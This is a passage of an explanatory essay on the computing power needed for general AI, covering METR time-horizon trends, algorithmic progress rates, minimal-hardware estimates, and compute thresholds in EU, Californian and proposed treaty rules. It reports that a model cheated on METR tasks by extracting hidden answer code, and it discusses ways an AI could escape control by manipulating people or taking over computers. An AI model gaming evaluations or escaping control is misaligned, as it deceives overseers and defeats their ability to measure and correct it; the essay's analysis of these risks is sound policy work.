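Only the last column relates to a computing requirement, and only loosely. METR plots horizons against release dates, not FLOP, so the trend gives a date but doesn't show which changes along the way caused the improvement. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, while the 196-day figure includes years when developers trained models very differently. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But a curve that later flattens can also look exponential at first,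 so the good fit is weak evidence about the next few years.

Extending the line also assumes that these tasks represent work in general. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### When the tasks ran out

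In version 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but a month later it described even this suite as nearly saturated in a progress report (METR, 2026). In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves nearly every task, the suite can't show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

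Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. As Newsroom America reports, some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker where success takes judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

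Data from actual research suggest much shorter horizons than the benchmark does. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. At those rates, their 50% horizon is at most a few hours. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's plot badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

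Naam is right about the level, but the growth rate is less clear. In March the same two success rates were 23% and 13%. The agents now do better on the longer tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon at that level of reliability has more than doubled in well under a year. Naam bases his argument on the horizon at 80% success, which grew much more slowly from June to October. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. The 80% figure suits someone who needs an AI to work unsupervised, while someone who can check its results and discard the failures can use the horizon at the lower success rate.

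### How fast the requirement falls

A forecast also needs the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Researchers measure it by estimating the training compute of models from different years and comparing how much it took to reach the same score. Companies rarely retrain an old design on new data, so researchers use statistics to separate the effects of size, data and method.

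The best-known estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who extended a scaling law so that each passing year counts as extra parameters and data. They found that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. A later paper from Ho's group, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts results from many tests on a common scale and estimates a fall of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year by drawing a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025.

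Suppose an AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train today, and each rate holds for three years.

| Fall in the requirement per year | Total fall over three years | Requirement after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | none | 10^30 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4×10^28 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 5×10^27 |
| 16 times | 4,100 times | 2×10^26 |
| 50 times | 125,000 times | 8×10^24 |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 5×10^24 |

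At threefold, the requirement would still be about 70 times the estimate for Grok 4's training run, but at sixteenfold it would be less than half that estimate.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The higher figure probably overstates the savings, because reasoning models reduce training compute partly by using more computation for each answer, and newer models may have been trained on the test questions.

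The estimated saving also depends on the chosen level of performance, as it did with AlexNet. Epoch AI explains that old methods can reach an easy level with a little more computation, which makes better algorithms look less important, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. In a later essay, Epoch AI says that relaxing the statistical assumptions can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a developer who knows the latest methods but lacks the data would get only part of the saving.

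The highest rates can't hold for long at a fixed level of performance. If the computation needed to match GPT-3 had fallen 60-fold every year since 2020, the 300 GHz machine could have trained an equally good model in 40 seconds by 2025. At 16-fold a year, training would have taken about eight hours. At threefold, it would have taken four years, which is believable.

MIRI also states explicitly that its figure is for catching up with a level that some model has already reached. Catching up is easier because developers know the level is attainable and can train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. The rate is therefore more useful for estimating how soon others will have enough computing power to match an existing ability than when anyone will have enough to build the first general intelligence.

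### Why training compute predicts less than it did

If GPT-5 had continued the hundredfold increases of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for text prediction alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

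Epoch AI attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, and expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. Only a developer who already knows the training method can skip most of those experiments.

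Reinforcement learning weakens the link further because it works best where a program can check the answer and is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a lot in what they can do, depending on how their developers divided that compute.

Ability can also rise faster while computation grows at the same pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check this,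 because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also cautioned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check.

The computation a model uses while working has grown as well. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to the same Russian article that gives the success rates. AISI paid $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price $2,400 would buy nearly 3 billion tokens. A model with 10^11 active parameters would use about 6×10^20 FLOP to process that many tokens, so a thousand such researchers would use 2×10^26 FLOP in a year, almost half the estimate for training Grok 4. The true amount may be several times lower, because agents reread the same text many times and operators can cache much of that work.

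## The smallest machine that might suffice, and limits built on it

The lowest estimates of the hardware needed for general intelligence are within the capacity of computers that became obsolete decades ago. These estimates matter for policy because several laws and proposed treaties set thresholds for the computation used to train an AI model, or restrict how many chips one site may hold, and such limits can't stop an AI that needs less than they allow.

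### A home computer of 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the lowest figures in a 2021 online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about whether governments could control AI as they control nuclear weapons. Ngo asked how much further better algorithms could stretch existing hardware, and mentioned the 44-fold saving that researchers had found for AlexNet. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence at human speed out of a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He added that the result might have worse fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know".

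Ngo explained that he meant what human researchers could achieve in about a decade. Yudkowsky then said he wouldn't be surprised if the best human ingenuity could ever do was AGI on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand. Both figures are therefore guesses about the limits of programming, not about any AI that people might build soon.

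He gave no calculation, but reasoned that switching to a different algorithm often saves far more computing power than running the same one efficiently. For example, neural networks with many layers didn't work, however large people made them, until researchers found a way around the problem in about 2006. Ngo doubted that another such shift was coming, because he thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over decades.

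Yudkowsky was less extreme about the near term. He thought governments that controlled all the chips used for training could keep an AGI locked up for seven years while software became 44 times more efficient, if its dangers were as clearly marked as a nuclear bomb's. After a new paradigm, they would have to control individual graphics cards.

The 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes doubts that this can hold enough knowledge for human-level work, and thinks the processor is too slow to make up for the missing knowledge by working things out as needed. A 286 at 12.5 MHz moves at most 12.5 megabytes per second, so it takes at least about 1.3 seconds to read its full memory once.

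Vision is a harder test of a 286's speed. Suppose the machine has to catch a ball using a camera with 320 by 240 grey pixels. A simple filter that combines each pixel with its eight neighbours takes nine multiplications of 13 cycles and nine additions of 7 cycles, or 180 cycles per pixel. That is 1.1 seconds per picture, by which time the ball has landed. But a better program could look at one pixel in sixteen, which takes 0.07 seconds, and then follow only the area around the ball. So the calculation shows only that filtering every pixel is too slow, not that a 286 can't catch a ball. In any case, Yudkowsky was willing to give up skills of this kind.

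The memory limit is harder to get around. Sixteen megabytes would hold about 50 books as compressed text, with no room left for the program. A slow disk could hold more. Nobody has shown that human-level intelligence can't fit in so little space, but there is no evidence that it can.

### A gaming card

Byrnes makes a more modest claim and explains his reasoning. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and 85% that a high-end gaming computer in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By human-level he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is far more than most definitions of AGI require. Both estimates assume that the method has been widely known for three years, giving programmers time to make it efficient.

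He starts from the synapse calculation but chooses lower inputs than Carlsmith, whose range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

He rejects the higher count of 10^15 synapses because it seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and repeated rounding up. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is generous, since one plausible model of a neuron's branches needs only simple logical operations.

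Byrnes then argues that even this estimate is too high, because it still includes the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them, but this takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes thinks copying neurons is like simulating the calculator. He would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 to account for this, and says he offers no justification for the number. That would leave 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, so he calls 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of an RTX 4090, a very conservative upper bound.

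An example he added in 2025 gives some idea of the size of this factor. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. Less exact copies of it ran the same games on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s, but a faithful copy needed a 3 GHz computer, with a clock about 120 times as fast.

The analogy is good, but it works because people know that the calculator is multiplying, so they can replace its transistors with a multiplication. Nobody can yet make such a replacement for most of the brain, and Byrnes says his biggest doubt is that researchers may miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force.

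Paul Christiano has suggested that chess gives another reason to expect low requirements. It once seemed to demand all of a person's intelligence, but a program needs much less than an insect's brain to play it better than any human. In a rough check, Byrnes found that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

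Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much higher requirement. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was 3×10^17 FLOP/s for five years after the first AGI. He suspected the forecasters were assuming a larger version of existing language models instead of a better algorithm.

### How much memory a mind needs

Byrnes also argues that the brain holds surprisingly little information. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts. GPT-3 might compress to 100 GB, and he guesses that it holds a hundred times as much of this knowledge as any person. That would put 1 GB in a tenth of the cortex and 10 GB in all of it. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all of that 100 times per second.

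In 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books would take up about 3 GB as compressed text. Byrnes says the change hardly affects his conclusion, but 100 GB does not fit in the card's 24 GB of memory. The rest would have to go in the computer's ordinary memory, which is more than ten times slower.

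He answers that a person doesn't search everything they know for each thought. Someone may look at a painting without being reminded of a drawing from school, then see the resemblance at once when a friend mentions the drawing. If most knowledge goes unused at any given moment, the machine needs to read only a small part of it at a time, much as a mixture-of-experts model does.

The main technical reply to Byrnes quantifies the objection that a graphics card wastes much of its arithmetic on a network as sparsely connected as the brain. The commenter accepted the figure of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, but calculated that a card running the network as a full grid would have to process at least 10^15 connections, most of them zeros, 100 times per second. That takes 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s at peak speed.

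Skipping the zeros avoids the wasted arithmetic, but memory bandwidth then becomes the limit. At one byte read per operation, the network needs 10^14 bytes per second and a single card supplies 10^12, so the commenter calculated that it would take 100 cards. That may be too few, because 100 cards have 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, while 10^14 synapses at one byte each take up 100 terabytes, enough to fill more than 4,000 cards.

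An engineer who designs AI chips estimated that 68 terabytes of memory and 6.8×10^16 operations per second might suffice. That would take about 960 accelerators, costing perhaps $50 million. Most of the operations come from updating every synapse each millisecond. The memory figure doesn't depend on the update rate.

Byrnes replied that these calculations apply only if the program has a counterpart for each neuron. The brain may represent an idea by a scattered set of active neurons because neurons are slow and unreliable, but a program could represent the same idea by a serial number. He also noted that language models and speech programs do useful work with a tiny fraction of 68 terabytes.

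Other critics said he had confused the information a brain stores with the capacity it needs. Reading from a very compact store can take a lot of computation. Some programs, for example, compress a three-dimensional scene into a small neural network, but have to run the full network to look up a single point. A program could find the point much faster in a larger file with an index. The brain's extra synapses might make it faster in the same way.

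To test this, Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, the language-related tenth of the cortex would use 3×10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3×10^11 FLOP for one step of prediction and correction, ten times less, which suggests that the brain's bulky storage doesn't save computation. But the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives 10^12 FLOP for that step, only about three times less than the brain. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s instead, it would use about three times less than GPT-3, so the comparison is too rough to decide whether the brain's storage saves computation.

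Byrnes later conceded part of the point about capacity. He now thinks spare capacity helps a brain learn by letting it track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He guesses that this matters for fewer than 1% of the signals between neurons, and that a much smaller store would be enough for the rest.

His estimate is reasonable for an ideal program but speculative for the first AGI anyone builds. The replies show that a program organised like the brain probably wouldn't run on one gaming card, but not that a program has to be organised that way.

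### Looking for a safe computer

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Joshua Cogliati asks which computers are too small to be dangerous. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium they can safely bring together. Cogliati wants a similar way to calculate, from a computer's speed and memory, whether any program could turn it into a dangerous AGI.

He reasons that an AI could escape human control by manipulating people or its physical surroundings, or by taking over other computers. Manipulating people requires fluent language, and manipulating the surroundings requires some ability to simulate them. A computer that can neither use language fluently nor simulate its surroundings should therefore be safe.

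The Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, has 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of memory. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, and a typical adult knows about 20,000. Language programs also need to store something about meaning, often as a list of at least 100 numbers for each word, and at one byte per number even 1,000 words wouldn't fit. A simulation fares no better. For a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 particles, with nine 4-byte numbers for each, the starting and final states take up

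2 × 1,000 × 9 × 4 = 72,000 bytes

Cogliati concludes that a single Commodore 64 is almost certainly safe. He then works upwards:

| Computer | Memory | FLOP/s | Cogliati's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 2.5×10^4 | almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | 8 MiB | 1.6×10^8 | probably safe from accidents |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap small computer | 4 GiB | 1.35×10^10 | unknown, but thousands together are probably dangerous |
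| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 8×10^13 | probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | 1,000 TiB | 6×10^16 | almost certainly dangerous |

The fastest machine on the ladder is 2.4×10^12 times as fast as the slowest. Cogliati says he doesn't know how to reduce this gap without a better theory.

His argument for the Commodore is persuasive but isn't a proof, because it covers only programs that store words and particles in familiar ways, and a proof would have to cover every possible program. He admits that compression would help with the vocabulary. The argument also leaves out the third escape route he describes. Computer viruses have spread for decades without fluent language or physics, and a small program that takes over larger computers can use their memory too. He therefore calls the Commodore safe only if it has no network connection, and counts a disk drive as additional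 memory.

The case for the Cray-1 is that people have had such machines for half a century, and desktops of similar speed since the late 1990s, without creating an AGI. He adds that a fruit fly's brain has roughly comparable resources and isn't generally intelligent. This is evidence that people are unlikely to create an AGI on such a machine by accident, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible. Yudkowsky's estimate, a home computer from 1995, is close to the Cray-1 in speed. Both estimates can be right, because Yudkowsky had in mind the best program that people might write after centuries of work.

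The entry for Watson depends partly on an error. Cogliati writes that Google trained its LaMDA language model at 123 teraflops for 57.7 days, so Watson could have trained it in under a year. But 123 teraflops is the speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024 chips. The training took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, which would have taken Watson 140 years. Watson could still have run the finished model easily.

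For the top of the range, Cogliati uses Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 2×10^16 calculations per second. With Carlsmith's 10^15 instead, the gap between the brain and the Commodore is still a factor of 4×10^10. Accepting the Cray-1 as safe narrows the gap to a factor of about 6 million. The 300 GHz machine, at 10^13 FLOP/s, falls within even this narrower gap, so Cogliati's method can't classify it as safe or dangerous.

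He suggests narrowing the gap with harmless experiments, such as measuring how little memory and speed a program needs to play expert chess or Go. These would show how much a small machine can do with good programming, though not whether the same holds for general intelligence.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have not tried to find the smallest dangerous machine. They use training compute to decide which models deserve attention.

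The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing one or change the threshold.

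California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither law forbids training a model above the threshold.

Some campaigners want to ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, as Miotti (2023) proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to its *Summary* (2026), MIRI made the proposal because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

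*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The next table applies these limits to training runs whose size is known or estimated.

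| Training run | FLOP | EU | California and New York | Proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15×10^23 | below | below | monitored |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8×10^24 | below | below | banned |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8×10^25 | above | below | banned |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6×10^25 | above | below | banned |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5×10^26 | above | above | banned |

The thresholds don't track ability closely. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5. It has the same design as K2.5, which used less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold.

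### What fits under a limit

Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. That is about 1,600 times the speed of the 300 GHz machine, 160 times Byrnes's estimate for a human-level AGI, and 16 times Carlsmith's central figure. The sixteen-chip limit therefore wouldn't prevent anyone from running an AGI that already existed. It also wouldn't stop people from running today's open models, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory and Kimi K2.6 needs 500 GB.

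Scher and colleagues know this, and say that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controlling how people run one would take much more intrusive measures. Their chip limit is meant to slow training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24.

This works only if training keeps needing as much computation as it does now. Byrnes points out that raising a person to the age of 20 takes only 20 times the computation of a year's work by the adult, whereas Karnofsky's ratio for AI is in the hundreds of millions. At 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years of a brain's activity comes to 6×10^22 FLOP. That is 1/160 of the European threshold, and the sixteen chips could perform that much computation in under four months. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the total would be below even the treaty's threshold for monitoring.

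No one knows how to train an AI that efficiently, but the figure shows how much the thresholds depend on today's methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would fail if a method that needs far less computation succeeded.

Ordinary progress in algorithms has the same effect more gradually. The next table shows how long it would be before a year of training on each machine could match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. The figures are for machines running at 40% of peak speed, under three of the published rates of algorithmic progress.

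| Machine | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s | 1.5 years | 11 months | 7 months |
| One RTX 4090 | 6 years | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| The 300 GHz machine | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |

The table leaves out memory, which would limit the gaming card in particular, and the higher rates probably can't last. Even at the lowest rate, which Scher and colleagues use, ordinary computers would eventually be enough. Their treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

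A cap on large runs might by itself slow some of that research. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes improvements that help at every size, such as layer normalisation, from those that help mainly in large models. Researchers restricted to small runs could still find the first kind but would have trouble noticing the second.

Training thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses while it works. A developer who stays just under a limit can let the model reason for longer, which on some tasks improves results about as much as training with ten times the computation. A few years of algorithmic progress would bring a larger gain, but longer reasoning is available immediately.

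Finally, people can link small machines. Five sites with sixteen H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. Slow connections between sites waste much of that capacity, though newer training methods waste less because they exchange results less often. Splitting a run would make it harder to detect but not lawful under the treaty, because the legal thresholds count a model's total training compute wherever the chips are. Cogliati would allow for linked machines by setting any hardware limit at least a thousand times below the level believed to be dangerous. For the treaty's sixteen chips, that would mean a limit of about 1.6×10^13 FLOP/s per owner, a fifth of the speed of one RTX 4090.

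In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati argues that an AI that takes care not to harm anyone may need more computing power than one that doesn't, because it has more to work out. A low limit could fall between the two amounts and allow only the careless kind. A commenter replied that a higher limit would hardly help, because the chance of getting a harmless AGI by luck is tiny. The commenter's point is stronger, since Cogliati offers no evidence that the gap is wide enough for a limit to fall within it.

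### Choosing models for scrutiny

Much of this criticism applies less to the existing laws, which use a threshold as a filter, than to a ban. Developers know roughly how much computation a run will take before they start it, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Large runs are also difficult to hide because they need expensive hardware and a lot of electricity. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. Small developers rarely train anything so large, so they generally don't have to deal with the rules.

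The computation threshold still has to change as methods improve, and European law allows this. It also needs to be paired with a way to cover capable models trained with less computation, such as the European Commission's power to designate them individually. California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

Setting the limit for a ban is harder, because it has to be lower than the training compute of any dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much that is. They chose 10^24 out of caution, because they think setting the limit too high is far worse than setting it too low. If it proves too high, lowering it later won't get back a model that people have already copied.

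## How to find why two estimates disagree

Two published estimates of the computing power needed for general intelligence can differ by a factor of a million even when neither contains an arithmetic error, often because they estimate different things. The seven questions below usually show where the difference comes from. They are best asked in order, because a mismatch on an early one can make the rest of the comparison meaningless.

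### Seven questions

1. Is the estimate for training or for running? A total in FLOP can't be compared with a speed in FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's report, points out that the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it, but people disagree widely about how. Training costs 20 times as much as a year of running if one goes by Byrnes's comparison with human upbringing, and hundreds of millions of times as much on Karnofsky's figures. That is a difference of about seven orders of magnitude.
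2. What must the AI be able to do? In Epoch AI's direct approach, requiring a convincing text ten times as long raises the training compute by 6.5 orders of magnitude. A lower target doesn't always go with a lower estimate, though. The Metaculus forecasters' figure was about 3.5 orders above Byrnes's, for an AI that would have to do much less than his. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests that an enormous language model might pass their test by brute force.
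3. Is it the first such system or the best possible one? The first program to do something new usually wastes a lot of computation, and later versions waste less. This can easily account for two to four orders.
4. How much of the brain's detail does the computer copy? The estimates run from 10^14 FLOP/s for matching what a brain can do to 10^25 for tracking the chemicals inside its cells, a range of 11 orders.
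5. Does the arithmetic suit the hardware? A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* put the requirement for running a network as sparse as the brain on graphics cards at 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^14, which adds three orders.
6. How fast do algorithms improve? Over three years, the published rates reduce the requirement by anything from 27 to 216,000 times, so the choice of rate can matter by almost four orders.
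7. Is the number a lower bound, an upper bound or a best guess? Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s is two to three orders above what he thinks an efficient program would need. Epoch AI takes off three orders to turn an upper bound of 10^35 FLOP into a central estimate.

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some progress twice. For example, the step from the first system to the best one is largely algorithmic progress.

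### One gaming card or a million dollars an hour

Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single RTX 4090 gaming card could run a human-level AGI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave a 0.4% probability that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated that running an AI with a brain's computing power would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023.

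Both of these hardware estimates are for running an AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimate that training would take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. Comparing that with Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s gives a gap of at least 16 orders of magnitude, but most of the gap comes from comparing a total with a rate. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 6×10^22 FLOP, while the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's training figures is 30 years at 10^21 FLOP/s. These two training totals differ by about seven orders of magnitude, nearly all of which comes from the disagreement about how many FLOP/s it takes to run an AI.

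The two estimates have different targets. Byrnes's AGI has to do science as well as John von Neumann, but it needs no body and has no deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require an AI that costs less than $25 an hour, including its share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. The difference in targets hardly affects the FLOP/s, since both estimates start from a whole brain, but it explains much of the gap between 75% and 0.4%. Byrnes also assumes that somebody already knows how to build the AI, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 60% chance that anyone will find the algorithms in time and, if someone does, a 40% chance that anyone will find a way to train AIs faster than people learn.

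Byrnes assumes a program that people have spent three years making efficient. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the first AGIs may be very inefficient, but they also give reasons why an AI might need less computing power than a brain. For instance, an AI that answers telephones doesn't have to run a sense of smell or athletic reflexes at the same time. They therefore divide the possible requirements into ten steps, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, and give each a probability of 10%.

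The two estimates differ mostly because they model the brain at different levels of detail. The table uses the upper end of Byrnes's range and the lower end of the other estimate's range.

| Assumption | Byrnes | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Calculations per second at each synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FLOP per calculation | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
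| Total FLOP/s | 10^14 | 10^20 | 1,000,000 |

The factor of 10 comes from Cotra's synapse count, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adopt. (The upper end of their range, 10^21, also includes her tenfold allowance for inefficient design.) They add the factor of 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times per second, and determining whether it fires takes computation even when it doesn't. They compare counting only the spikes to estimating the size of a file by counting only its 1s. The comparison holds only if something important changes at a synapse between spikes.

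The factor of 1,000 rests mainly on the size of David Beniaguev's network, which uses about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one model neuron. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which seem unnecessary if it only stores one number. But a synapse also has to grow, repair itself and run on very little energy, and predicting a neuron, like predicting a hurricane, may take far more computation than the neuron itself performs. Both factors also depend on the same picture of the brain, in which complicated neurons recalculate their state many times per second, so someone who doubts that thinking depends on so much detail would reject both.

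Paul Christiano tested the result against existing programs in the discussion under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the paper. By his estimate, it implies 1 to 10 million FLOP for every spike that reaches a synapse. Matching human vision should then take millions of times more computation than anyone has ever used, yet programs already do as well as people on a range of visual tests. Sanders replied that AI is far better than brains at some tasks, and that he and Allyn-Feuer don't think a program has to simulate neurons precisely. Christiano then asked why brain size should predict how much computation it takes to automate a job if it doesn't predict how much vision takes. His objection is strong for skills that programs have already matched, such as vision, but weaker for the rest, because there is no program to compare.

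Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more careful than Byrnes about whether the arithmetic suits the hardware. They assume that an H100 accelerator does useful work at only a quarter of its top advertised speed, whereas Byrnes uses his card's peak speed. If an AGI had to be as sparsely connected as the brain, the commenter's 10^17 FLOP/s would replace Byrnes's 10^14, and the gap between the two estimates would shrink from six orders of magnitude to three.

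Neither estimate uses a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Byrnes allows three years for optimisation, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for better algorithms in their wide range of computing requirements. Nvidia's chips had been improving by about 27% a year per dollar, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a dollar to buy 10 to 100 times as much computation by 2043. Byrnes doesn't need better hardware, because the card he chose was already on sale.

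Finally, Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s is an upper bound, while the estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 is a best guess about the brain and the middle of a wide range for AI. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe his results as a range from 10^15 to 10^21, which makes 10^15 look like his minimum.

Converting everything to dollars makes the disagreement easier to see. At the price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, 4×10^14 FLOP/s cost $1 an hour in 2023, so 10^16 FLOP/s cost $25 an hour.

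| Requirement | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's gaming card | 8.3×10^13 | $0.21 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | $2.50 |
| The most that $25 an hour could buy | 10^16 | $25 |
| The commenter's sparse network | 10^17 | $250 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, brain | 10^20 to 10^21 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |

The two sides therefore disagree about whether an AGI would need more or less than 10^16 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 10% probability to 10^16 or less, and Byrnes gives that range at least 75%. His conclusion that an AGI would be cheap to run would hold even with a fairly large error in his estimate. He notes that eight linked A100 chips, which are more than ten times as fast as his card, already rented for less than $10 an hour in 2023.

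The paper's long argument about electricity is part of the same disagreement about computing power, because the electricity cost depends on the assumed FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that an AI running at 10^21 FLOP/s would need a million H100s, each using about 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, for a total of $100,000 an hour. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the same calculation gives one cent an hour.

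### How errors multiply

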